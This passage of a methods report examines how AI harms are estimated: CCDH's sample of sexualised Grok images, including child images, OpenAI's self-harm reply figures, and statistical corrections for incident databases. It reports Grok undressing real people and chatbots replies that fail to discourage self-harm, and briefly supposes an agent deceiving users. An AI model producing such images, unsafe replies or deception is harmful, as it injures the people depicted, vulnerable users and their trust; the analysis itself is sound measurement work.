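The posts on X are a convenience sample, meaning that researchers used the cases they could find, and each case's chance of selection is unknown. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, was able to use a random sample instead. Users of X had been asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualised pictures, often by digitally undressing people in real photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so CCDH could sample them without relying on complaints.

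CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). CCDH counted 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, or 65%, according to its results table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to all the images gives an estimate of about three million.

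Every image had the same chance of selection, so an analyst can also calculate how far the estimate might be off. Each sampled image stands for about 230 posted ones. With a sample this large, chance alone would move the estimated total by only about 30,000 in either direction. The New York Times (2026) reports that 101 of the sampled images were sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated more than 23,000 in total. That estimate is proportionally less precise because it rests on only 101 images, and its range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. An analyst can't calculate a comparable range for the 698 incidents on X, because nobody knows how likely each real incident was to appear there.

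Random selection doesn't remove classification errors. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) notes that CCDH used AI to help sort the images. A small error rate hardly matters for sexualised images in general, because they make up most of the sample. But the base-rate problem returns for images of children, which are rare. If software wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the other images, it would add about 20 false cases to a count of 101. People therefore need to check every image flagged in this category, which is practical with only 101.

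A separate New York Times analysis supports the overall scale. The newspaper used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January and another to judge whether they were sexual, then reviewed a selection by hand. The Decoder reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, or about 200,000 a day. This is compatible with CCDH's figure, which works out at about 270,000 a day but also includes men and children.

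The estimate covers only images that Grok posted publicly on X in those 11 days. It leaves out images that users made privately or in the separate Grok app. The 65% reflects a craze, so it would be a poor guide to how people use Grok in an ordinary month. The estimate also doesn't measure the number of victims, since one person may appear in hundreds of images, or how many images depict real people who never consented.

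Bordoloi proposes that researchers study AI misbehaviour in a similar way, by sampling the ordinary chats of perhaps 100 users. The principle is sound, but the sample would be much too small for rare behaviour. If an agent deceives its user once in 10,000 conversations and each of the 100 users has 50 conversations, the researchers should expect 0.5 cases and would probably find none. Sexualised images were easy to measure because they made up most of what Grok was posting and the posts were public. Conversations with chatbots and coding agents are mostly private, so only the companies that hold the logs could draw a random sample large enough to measure such rare behaviour.

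## Estimating harm relative to use

Outsiders can't sample private conversations the way they could sample Grok's public images, so they have to estimate a denominator from partial figures. Their choice of denominator can change the harm rate. Santoro shows this with AI in hospitals, where an analyst could divide harm to patients by the number of outputs the software produces, clinical decisions it informs, or hospital stays in which it plays any part. Suppose ten patients are harmed in 1,000 stays, and each stay triggers 200 outputs. The rate is one harm per 100 stays, or one per 20,000 outputs. If the hospital adds software that doubles the number of outputs, the rate per output halves, although patients are no safer.

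### Writing a question that can be counted

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, propose a method for working with partial figures. The analyst first writes a monitoring question with four parts. A preprint of the study, dated 8 May 2026, includes this question about chatbots:

| Part | Meaning | Chatbot question |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | People living in the United States |
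| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | Using conversational AI for emotional support |
| Risk event | The harm to count | A reply that encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The period of each count | One calendar year |

A narrower question is more informative but harder to answer. For example, an analyst who asks how many teenagers died by suicide with a chatbot's help will find few exact matches in an incident database and many partial ones, such as cases where an adult died or a teenager survived. Mengesha and colleagues suggest widening the question when partial matches greatly outnumber exact ones.

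### Separate estimates for harm and exposure

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for each period. The method depends on the evidence available:

| Tier | Evidence | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One authoritative source, such as a mandatory register | Takes the figure from it |
| 2 | Several partial sources | Combines them into a plausible range |
| 3 | No usable figures | Asks experts for a range |
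| 4 | A range wider than a factor of 100, or experts who can't agree | Abstains |

A database's verified count gives a minimum for harm. For a maximum, the analyst can use a broader category, such as all investment fraud when the question is about fraud with deepfakes. The database gives no comparable minimum for exposure. An analyst can learn almost nothing about the number of chatbot conversations from 17 recorded cases of dangerous replies, so both ends of the exposure range have to come from proxy measures, such as surveys and market shares.

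If both ends of a range rise between periods, the analyst can say the quantity rose. If they move in opposite directions, experts have to judge the trend. Trends are often more reliable than totals because a constant error cancels out. A source that includes one harm in 20 every year gives a total that is far too low, but its count still doubles when harm doubles. This advantage disappears if that share changes.

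Finally, the analyst compares the two trends. Harm per exposure is rising if harm grows faster than exposure, and falling if it grows more slowly.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If the analyst can't determine one of the trends, the question is Unclassifiable. Mengesha and colleagues recommend urgent attention for Escalating harms and targeted protection for Concentrating ones, where fewer people are exposed but each faces more danger. The labels describe only the direction of the trends, so a Receding harm may still affect more people than an Escalating one.

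### OpenAI's figures on self-harm

The study's main chatbot estimate relies on figures from OpenAI alone, including an estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gives that figure, also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

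These units are easy to confuse. heise's *ChatGPT*, an article on a German technology site, applies the 0.15% to conversations and gets 1.2 million a week. With 800 million weekly users, the correct result is 1.2 million people, each of whom may have had several such conversations.

The base-rate problem makes the 0.15% figure uncertain, because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.05% of users, a third of the 0.15% would be false alarms. OpenAI calls the figure an initial estimate that may change materially. It gave no figure for 2024, so any estimate for that year has to assume a similar share.

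OpenAI also measured how well its models reply. Its October 2025 update to GPT-5 improved most of the results, but by very different amounts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an improvement in replies to users who express an intent to harm themselves. When OpenAI retested the versions from before and after the update for the system card of GPT-5.1, a later model, it found no improvement on that measure.

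| Measurement | Compared with | Failures before | Failures after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real use | Earlier GPT-5 | Not published | Not published | 65% |
| Clinicians' ratings of hard conversations | GPT-4o, an older model | Not published | Not published | 52% |
| Automated test on over 1,000 hard conversations | Earlier GPT-5 | 23% | 9% | 61% |
| Self-harm intent, addendum | August GPT-5 | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
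| Self-harm intent, GPT-5.1 card | August GPT-5 | 10.7% | 10.7% | None |

In the GPT-5.1 card, failures on a related measure, which covers requests for self-harm instructions, still fell from 14.2% to 5.7%. The update therefore probably made ChatGPT safer, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. Clinicians also disagreed about some of the replies, with agreement between 71% and 77%.

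### More harm from safer conversations

To estimate harm, Mengesha and colleagues multiplied exposure by an assumed share of undesired replies. They used 60% for 2024. For 2025 they also used 20% and 8%, presumably for the first version of GPT-5 and its October update. They extended OpenAI's figures to other chatbots, which assumes that those chatbots' users show suicidal intent as often as OpenAI's users and receive replies of the same quality.

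| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harm (undesired replies) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.67 |
| Harm per exposure | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

Harm per exposure fell by 44%, but total harm rose by 67% because exposure tripled. This makes the trajectory Mitigating. If the rate had stayed at 0.60, 2025 would have had 7.2 million undesired replies instead of 4 million. A company deciding whether its safeguards work should look mainly at the falling rate, while a crisis service planning its staffing should look at the rising total.

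The 60% figure is the least reliable input because OpenAI chose difficult cases for its tests and cautions that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". If all the assumed shares were ten times too high, the totals would fall to 240,000 and 400,000, but the classification would stay the same, so it is more reliable than the totals.

The assumed improvement may also be too large. A drop from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%, whereas the clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o. A 52% reduction would lower the initial 60% share to 29% after the update. OpenAI's figures do not clearly support a large improvement before October. If the first version of GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o, the rate for 2025 would be higher than 0.33, though still below 0.60 if the October update worked.

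Under the OECD's definitions, most of the 4 million undesired replies would be hazards rather than incidents. Some conversations are also more dangerous than others. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes work to keep safeguards reliable in long conversations. If people move from short conversations to long ones, the danger could grow even if the number of conversations stays the same.

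### The same question with another denominator

The May preprint classified self-harm involving chatbots as Escalating. It measured exposure by the number of people in the United States who used chatbots for emotional support, which it estimated at 64 million in 2024 and 88 million in 2025. No survey had asked about emotional support directly, so the researchers instead used survey answers about using ChatGPT to learn new things and for entertainment.

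The preprint used the incident databases to estimate harm. Full matches rose from 2 to 17 in the AIID and from 8 to 55 in the OECD monitor. Harm therefore seemed to grow about sevenfold, while exposure grew by about 40%. The researchers had low confidence in this result, partly because awareness and detection were limited in 2024.

The later calculation has a better denominator, because most people who use a chatbot for entertainment never discuss suicide with it and so cannot receive the kind of reply in question. However, its harm figure comes from assumed failure rates, while the databases record reported cases. Both trends could be real if replies became safer on average while more people recognised and reported a chatbot's part in an injury.

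### What the published percentages mean

The later version also expresses its classification as a set of percentages, which are 58.6% Mitigating, 31.6% Unclassifiable and 9.8% Escalating. To produce them, the researchers gave an uncertainty factor to each of the four inputs, harm and exposure in each year. For example, a factor of 2 on the 4 million undesired replies means that the true number has a 95% chance of being between 2 million and 8 million. Such a range follows from a log-normal distribution, in which a quantity is as likely to be half the estimate or less as it is to be double or more:

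**simulated value = estimate × e^(σZ), where σ = ln(uncertainty factor) ÷ 1.96**

Z is a random number from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A computer draws all four quantities many times, calculates the trends and classifies each draw. A change very close to zero counts as flat.

A plain calculation from the paper's inputs puts about 82% of draws in Mitigating and 14% in Escalating, with 4% too flat to classify. The published figures differ because the researchers then apply an adjustment, which they set out in the paper's Appendix E:

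1. They subtract the chance that harm per exposure rose from the chance that it fell, which gives 82% − 14% = 68%.
2. They do the same for exposure. It rose in almost every draw, so the result is close to 100%.
3. They multiply the two results, which leaves 68% for the four trajectories.
4. They divide the 68% in the original proportions, which gives about 58% Mitigating and 10% Escalating. The remaining 32% becomes Unclassifiable.

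The adjustment is meant to prevent a result from being treated as a finding when exposure is almost as likely to have fallen as risen. If exposure rose in 51% of draws and fell in 49%, almost all the weight would move to Unclassifiable. But on the paper's assumptions, the probability that the trajectory is Mitigating is about 82%, not the adjusted 58.6%. The 14% of draws that are Escalating already reflect the doubt about direction, so the adjustment counts that doubt twice.

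The simulation is also flawed because it draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm from exposure. Uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure roughly reproduce the published percentages. With those factors, about one draw in ten for 2024 has more undesired replies than conversations, which is impossible if each conversation counts at most once.

A better simulation would draw exposure and the share of undesired replies, then multiply them. Exposure would cancel out of the rate, so whether the rate fell would depend only on whether the share fell. If each year's average share could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the probability that it fell would be about 97%. That result would still depend on OpenAI's figures being representative of chatbots in general.

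### Can one company represent every chatbot?

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini and Character.AI, a service where users talk to AI characters, may differ from ChatGPT, and that OpenAI's share of the market is falling. The table shows how much this matters if all chatbots had a rate of 60% in 2024 and only ChatGPT improved, to 33%.

| ChatGPT's share of these conversations in 2025 | Overall rate if other chatbots stay at 60% | Rate at which other chatbots would cancel ChatGPT's improvement |
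|---|---|---|
| 80% | 39% | Impossible (over 100%) |
| 60% | 44% | 100% |
| 40% | 49% | 78% |

The overall rate falls in every row, so the Mitigating label doesn't require other chatbots to have improved. Other chatbots could reverse the label only if they had become much worse and handled a large share of the conversations. The preprint assumed that ChatGPT had 80% of personal use, but its share of these conversations could be much lower because people in distress may favour companion apps.

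The total is more sensitive to this assumption. If ChatGPT had 60% of the conversations and the others stayed at the old rate, there would have been about 5.3 million undesired replies in 2025 instead of 4 million. The average could also hide a group whose risk is growing, such as teenagers on one companion app. For a similar reason, Santoro argues for calculating rates separately for different groups of patients. If users keep moving from ChatGPT to chatbots with weaker safeguards, the average rate could rise without any chatbot becoming worse.

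Testing the assumption properly would require the other companies to publish comparable figures. Even OpenAI's later disclosures don't provide enough information to update the estimate. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but gives neither the starting rate nor a new estimate of how common such conversations are. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, which cuts failures by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which cuts them by three-quarters.

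### Why cyberattacks and deepfake scams were unclassifiable

Chatbot companies have records of their users' conversations, but nobody has a full record of what criminals attempt. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many financial organisations with at least 1,000 employees suffered data breaches after AI-enabled attacks. They compared the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025, using reports from the telecommunications company Verizon:

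| Size of organisation | Breaches in first year | Breaches in second year |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 117 | 50 |
| Unknown | 648 | 892 |
| Whole financial sector | 927 | 1,300 |

Breaches at large organisations appear to have fallen by more than half, while breaches across the sector rose by 40%. But if large organisations made up more than about 27% of the cases in each year where the organisation's size is unknown, breaches at large organisations rose. The mix of organisations that send data to Verizon also changes from year to year.

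None of the sources separates breaches that involved AI from those that did not. The researchers therefore assumed that AI plays some part in nearly all sophisticated attacks on the sector, which makes the question almost the same as asking about cyberattacks in general.

Exposure is even harder to estimate because it includes failed and undetected attacks. In the second year, about 96% of the recorded incidents at large organisations were breaches. Attackers almost certainly don't succeed that often, but companies probably deal with most failed attacks internally, so those attacks never enter Verizon's data. The researchers estimated that 1,500 to 2,500 organisations fit the question, but this counts possible targets, not attacks. They suggest that authorities that receive breach reports directly may have enough data to reach a classification.

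The best evidence on harm from deepfake investment scams comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Complaints about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI had no comparable section on AI the year before. Many victims may also not know that a video or voice was fake.

The trajectory depends on whether attempted scams grew faster than the number of victims. Security companies report that deepfakes detected worldwide quadrupled from 2023 to 2024, and that deepfake fraud attempts in call centres rose by 1,300% the following year. Neither figure measures investment scams aimed at US residents. Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely than not that attempts grew faster than harm, which would make the trajectory Mitigating, but they judge the evidence too weak to classify it.

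The May preprint classified these scams as Escalating because its measure of exposure was nearly flat. An analyst would get the same result using the number of American adults on the internet, which has stayed around 249 million since 2023. But that number measures how many people scammers could reach, not how often they try. Leaving the trajectory unclassified doesn't mean the harm is small, since people who complained to the FBI reported losing $8.65 billion to investment fraud of all kinds in 2025.

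## Correcting for missing, late and attention-driven reports

Even with a good estimate of exposure, an analyst can't estimate the number of harms from the number of reports without knowing the probability that a harm gets reported. Research on drug side effects gives some idea of how low that probability can be. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for side effects, then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had not been reported there.

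In the middle half of the studies, between 82% and 98% of side effects went unreported. An analyst with 100 reports would therefore estimate about 1,700 side effects using the median rate, but about 560 or 5,000 using the ends of that range. Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian hospital, by contrast, staff reported 72% of severe skin reactions. Reporting rates vary so much within medicine that a medical correction factor can't be applied to chatbots.

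### When a stable bias cancels out

A constant reporting probability cancels out of a trend, as dividing one year's expected reports by the previous year's shows:

**change in reports = change in exposure × change in harm per exposure × change in reporting probability**

Each change is the later value divided by the earlier one, so the last factor is 1 if the reporting probability stays the same.

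However, when the reporting probability is low, small changes in it have a large effect on the number of reports. If the share of harms that a source captures rises from 6% to 8%, reports increase by a third with no change in harm. A rise from 80% to 82% would increase reports by only 2.5%. To explain the 4.9-fold rise in incidents on X by itself, the reporting probability would have had to grow almost fivefold. That is impossible for a source that already captures half of all cases, but quite possible for one that captures 1%.

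A trend can also mislead when the reporting probability for each kind of harm stays the same but the mix of harms changes. In this invented example, the press reports half of all deaths and 1% of lesser injuries in both years:

| | Deaths | Lesser injuries | Total harms | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 150 |
| Year 2 | 200 | 5,000 | 5,200 | 150 |

The number of reports is flat, although deaths have doubled and total harms have almost halved. Tracking deaths and lesser injuries separately would show both changes.

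False entries don't cancel out either, because they add to the count instead of multiplying it. If a database has 50 real incidents and 50 false ones each year, and the real ones double, the total rises by only half.

Comparisons between groups can also mislead when the groups differ in how readily they report. If Germans are twice as likely as Italians to report an incident, and neither probability changes over time, the trend within each country is reliable, but comparing the two totals would be misleading. To find out whether the reporting probability has stayed the same, an analyst needs a second record that doesn't depend on the same reporters.

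### Self-driving cars as a test case

California has such a record for self-driving cars. Any company that tests them on public roads must report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and its total miles every year, or face penalties. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these reports to check how well the AIID's news-based entries track what happens on the road.

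Their approach comes from the surveillance of epidemics, where governments have to act before they have complete case counts. It has four steps:

1. Correct recent months for incidents that nobody has reported yet.
2. Divide the count by a measure of exposure.
3. Remove the estimated effect of media attention.
4. Look for dates when the level or trend changed, and assign each period to one of six phases.

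The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "endemic", meaning persistently common, and finally "rare and mitigated". They are meant to guide policy. For example, a rare harm might need only monitoring, while a rapidly expanding one might justify mandatory reporting.

Abraham and colleagues classified the AIID series and the DMV series separately, then compared them:

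| Comparison, January 2019 to February 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between monthly counts | 0.123 |
| Best correlation after shifting one series by up to six months | 0.199, not statistically significant |
| Months in the same phase | 15.3% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 9.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.062 |
| Dates of change | Three in the AIID, five in the DMV series, two in common |

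The two percentages give a kappa of (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, or almost no agreement beyond chance. The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but its stated dates span only 74, so the exact figures need some caution.

Sparse data explain much of the disagreement. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the rules label such months "no evidenced occurrence". No month in the DMV series received that label, so more than half of the months could not match. But even in the other 39 months, the two series matched only about 13 times.

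The comparison also tests only part of the method. Abraham and colleagues made no media adjustment for cars, because they considered spikes in coverage too brief to bias the record, and they had mileage only from December 2020 to November 2024. The two sources cover different events. The AIID includes incidents outside California and others involving Teslas under human supervision, while the DMV counts minor collisions that no newspaper would report. The result is strong evidence against inferring phases directly from news counts, but a fully corrected series might do better.

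The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company, shows how news coverage can mislead. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and Cruise suspended operations. Its collisions in the DMV record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, however, self-driving incidents were more frequent in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in coverage. The increase was small enough to be due to chance, but an analyst using only the AIID would have seen no sign that the suspension had reduced collisions.

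Adjusting for mileage adds only a little information. Dividing the 39 incidents in the AIID by 23.4 million autonomous miles gives a rate of 1.67 per million miles. The raw count was flat and the rate fell slightly, so Abraham and colleagues suggest that wider deployment accounts for the incidents and that the cars weren't becoming more dangerous. But the decline in the rate could easily be chance (p = 0.274), and the rate is hard to interpret because the incidents come from several states and the miles from only one.

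### What expert reading recovered

Abraham and colleagues then tried interpreting the AIID entries using knowledge of the industry. They set aside the Tesla cases, focused on California, and assumed that no company would knowingly make its cars less safe, so the number of incidents would depend mainly on miles driven. They identified three turning points in the entries: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a June 2022 crash that marked Cruise's arrival as a competitor, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023.

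The last two are reasonably close to changes the software found in the DMV series, in December 2021 and August 2023. It did not find these changes in the AIID. A reader can learn from one article that a company has left the market, but in a monthly count that article only adds one incident.

This is weaker evidence for expert panels than it may seem. The researchers acted as their own experts and knew how the industry had developed, so the test wasn't blind. Their key assumption also rules out the finding that would worry a regulator most, a rise in harm per mile. They accept that they identified changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. A fairer test would give the entries to several experts who hadn't seen the DMV data and ask each to date the changes.

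### Late reports

The most recent months in any database look artificially safe because some of their incidents haven't been reported yet. Epidemiologists correct for this with a technique called nowcasting:

**corrected count = incidents recorded so far ÷ share normally recorded by this point**

Suppose a database has 12 incidents for last month, and in the past only 40% of a month's incidents had appeared by this stage. The corrected count is 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30. If journalists have become quicker, so that 60% have already appeared, the correct estimate is 20 and the corrected count is ten too high. The formula also can't correct the count for a month with no entries, since zero divided by any share is zero, or account for incidents that nobody will ever report.

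Reporting delays differ greatly by subject. In the data that Abraham and colleagues used, the average delay was 170 days for self-driving cars. For deepfakes since 2021, the median was one day, and almost 98% of incidents appeared within four months. The researchers let the correction multiply the latest deepfake count by as much as five, so one or two extra early reports could noticeably change the end of the series. They classed self-driving cars as in "rapid expansion" in February 2025, the last month of their data, based on a corrected count of four incidents, but they forecast that the number would fall back to about 0.8 a month.

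Abraham and colleagues found that the number of self-driving incidents rose over the years when they counted by the date of the event, but fell when they counted by the date of the report. An analyst should use event dates to track trends in harm, and keep report dates to measure the delay between event and report.

### Adjusting for media attention

Incident counts can draw attention that later inflates them. In early 2026 Atherton wrote on the AIID's blog that fraud using deepfakes was "now a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Such coverage may prompt other journalists to look for cases, and their articles then become new entries in the database.

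For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used Google searches for the word as a measure of attention. They fitted a model to 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025:

**log(expected incidents) = constant + log(exposure) + time trend + b × search interest**

The coefficient b measures how strongly incidents rise with searches. An increase of one standard deviation in search interest, about 24 points on Google's 100-point scale, multiplies the expected number of incidents by an estimated 1.88. If a month with that much extra interest had 19 incidents, the adjustment would reduce the count to about ten.

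The estimate is very imprecise (p = 0.121). Given its standard error, the multiplier could be anywhere from about 0.85 to 4.2, and the adjusted figure anywhere from five to 22. Incidents can also cause searches, a problem that more data wouldn't solve. When sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024, many people presumably searched for the word because of the incident. An adjustment that treats those searches as a cause of reporting removes real harm from the series. An analyst could reduce this problem by using a measure of attention that individual incidents hardly affect, such as the number of journalists assigned to technology.

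### The deepfake break of March 2022

After these adjustments, the software found a lasting change in March 2022. For the next 43 months, the adjusted signal averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its mean for the whole period. The raw count surged only in 2023, so Abraham and colleagues argue that the risk had risen about a year earlier.

The rise is better supported than its date. With other settings, the analysis puts the main break in September 2021 or February 2022, and when the series is divided more finely, the highest-risk period begins only in January 2023. The researchers connect the March 2022 break with the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but their own list of tools dates Roop's "viral explosion" to 2023, too late for Roop to explain the break.

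The weakest part of the analysis is its measure of exposure. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues counted the stars, or bookmarks, given to eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They halved each star's weight every 24 months to allow for tools going out of use. But a person who stars a program may never run it, and the measure leaves out the use of commercial apps.

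In the most recent period, February to September 2025, the AIID recorded an average of 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest in the series. The adjusted signal was still close to normal because the number of stars had also grown. Harm per use may have returned to its earlier level if use grew as fast as the stars, but it rose if use grew more slowly, and the data can't distinguish between these cases. The model also includes a time trend that can accelerate, so the signal measures departures from a rising curve and can look normal while incidents keep increasing.

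The labels also depend on which rules are used. The six-phase rules classify the period since March 2022 as "endemic mitigated", meaning that controls are working, while a simpler three-phase version classifies it as "endemic unmitigated". Abraham and colleagues prefer the second label because they found no policy that had reduced the risk structurally, though they credit a TikTok rule change in August 2020 with a large temporary reduction. But the AIID was recording about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at the time, so each three-month window in that comparison would contain about one incident, which is far too few to judge a policy.

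### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Capture-recapture estimates how many incidents are missing from every list. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is already marked. With two incident databases, the estimate is:

**N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incidents in the two lists, and m is the number in both. Suppose one list has 200 incidents, the other has 150, and they share 60. The first list contains 60 of the second's 150, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 500. The two lists together contain 290 different incidents, so 210 would be missing from both.

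Capture-recapture estimates the total number of incidents by multiplying the sizes of two lists and dividing by the number of incidents that appear in both. It requires that appearing in one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. News-based databases violate this condition because they draw on much of the same coverage. Suppose the true total is 1,000. Independent lists of 200 and 150 incidents would share about 30. If shared news sources raise the overlap to 60, the estimate falls to 500, half the true number.

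Even lists with no sources in common can give a total that is too low if some incidents are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 deaths and 900 lesser injuries, and each list independently catches 80% of the deaths and 10% of the injuries:

| | True number | Each list | Both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 80 | 64 | 100 |
| Lesser injuries | 900 | 90 | 9 | 900 |
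| Calculated together | 1,000 | 170 | 73 | 396 |

Separate calculations give the true total, while the combined one gives less than half of it. Analysts should therefore split the lists by severity, country and type of system where they have enough cases. Nine shared injuries is already a small number, and missing three of those matches would raise the estimate based on them from 900 to 1,350.

Missed matches push the estimate upwards. If an analyst in the first example recognised only 40 of the 60 shared incidents, the estimated total would rise from 500 to 750. Specialisation has the same effect. If one database's editors search mainly in English and the other's in Portuguese, the databases will share few incidents even when each covers its own language well.

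For two news-based databases with careful matching, the result is best read as a rough minimum for the number of incidents of the kinds journalists report. The formula can't estimate harms that never become news, because they have no chance of entering either database.

### Comparing shares of reports

Drug-safety researchers often don't know how many people took a drug or what share of side effects they reported. They can still ask whether a particular side effect makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. The measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

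**PRR = share of the product's reports that concern the harm ÷ the same share for other products**

Suppose a consumer agency has 200 complaints about one chatbot, 30 of them about self-harm, and 1,000 complaints about other chatbots, 50 of them about self-harm. The shares are 15% and 5%, so the ratio between them is 3. If the first chatbot had twice as many users, or if its users were twice as likely to complain about every kind of problem, the agency would have 60 self-harm complaints out of 400 for that chatbot, and the ratio would still be 3.

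The ratio fails when people become more willing to report one harm from one product. Suppose 10 of the agency's 180 complaints about this chatbot involve self-harm, a ratio of 1.1. A widely covered lawsuit then leads 20 more users to report old self-harm experiences. The agency now has 30 self-harm complaints out of 200, and the ratio rises to 3, although the chatbot hasn't changed. Checking when the events happened would help, because a cluster of old cases reported just after the lawsuit suggests that publicity prompted the reports.

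Unrelated complaints can also hide a real problem. If a billing error leads to 400 more complaints about the chatbot, the 30 self-harm cases drop from 15% of 200 complaints to 5% of 600, and the ratio falls to 1. An analyst can recalculate without the billing complaints, but only after noticing them.

A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, not an estimate of how much more dangerous a product is. The method suits complaints databases better than news collections, where publicity largely determines which incidents appear.

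### Social media as a drug-safety signal

WEB-RADR, a three-year project of the EU's Innovative Medicines Initiative, examined whether social media could reveal drug side effects early (van Stekelenborg, Ellenius and colleagues, *Recommendations for the Use of Social Media in Pharmacovigilance*, 2019). Its main test, *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (2018), applied standard statistical methods to Twitter and Facebook posts about 75 drugs. The researchers looked for two sets of known problems: 200 validated safety signals and 62 changes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had made to drug labels.

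The social media posts revealed 16% of the problems in the first set and 6% of those in the second before they were established. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, revealed 33% and 27% respectively. The researchers advised against using social media for broad screening at the expense of other drug-safety work.

*The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance* argues that the WEB-RADR test was unfair because the software found side effects mainly by matching strings of text, a very basic approach even then. This is a good objection, since a language model can recognize a side effect in "my legs are killing me since I started these pills". WEB-RADR's poor results may therefore not apply to current studies of AI incidents on X.

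The type of site may also matter. Most of the studies reviewed in *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box Warnings, Labeling Changes, or Withdrawals* found signals between three months and nine years before regulators acted, mainly in health forums. But these studies worked backwards from known problems, so they don't show how many false alarms the same posts would have raised.

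Better software wouldn't change who posts. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared a patient review site with official FDA reports for the cholesterol drug atorvastatin. The people posting were about ten years younger on average, and 2.5% of their reports of pain were serious, compared with 38.2% in the FDA's data. Social media and official reports can therefore show different trends for the same drug even if both describe their cases accurately.

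### Learning from repeat reports

Deduplication normally discards extra reports of the same incident, but their number indicates how likely incidents are to be reported. If most incidents in a list have only one report, many others probably have none, whereas few are likely to have been missed if several people independently reported most of those listed.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, applied this idea to complaints about street trees in New York. The first report establishes that a problem exists. The analyst then counts further reports until an inspector arrives or a fixed period ends:

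**reporting rate = repeat reports ÷ total time observed after the first report**

Suppose a city tracks three fallen trees for 10, 20 and 30 days after their first reports and receives two, one and three repeat reports. That is six repeats in 60 days of tracking, or 0.1 a day per tree. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate, the average wait for a first report is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 days. The chance that anyone reports a tree within T days is 1 − e^(−rate × T), which is 63% for ten days. If every tree stays down for ten days and the city receives reports of 63 trees, about 100 probably fell.

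The calculation leaves out the first report because every tree in the data has one by definition. Including it would overstate how diligently people report.

Liu and colleagues estimated these average delays, adjusting for the tree's condition and the seriousness of the problem:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
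| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Residents report hazards sooner than hidden root damage, as one would expect. The method also did well when tested on storms, when researchers know roughly when trees fell. Because of the gap between the boroughs, a simple count would make Queens look safer relative to Manhattan than it is. Comparing counts per tree doesn't solve this, because areas with higher reporting rates had slightly fewer recorded incidents per tree.

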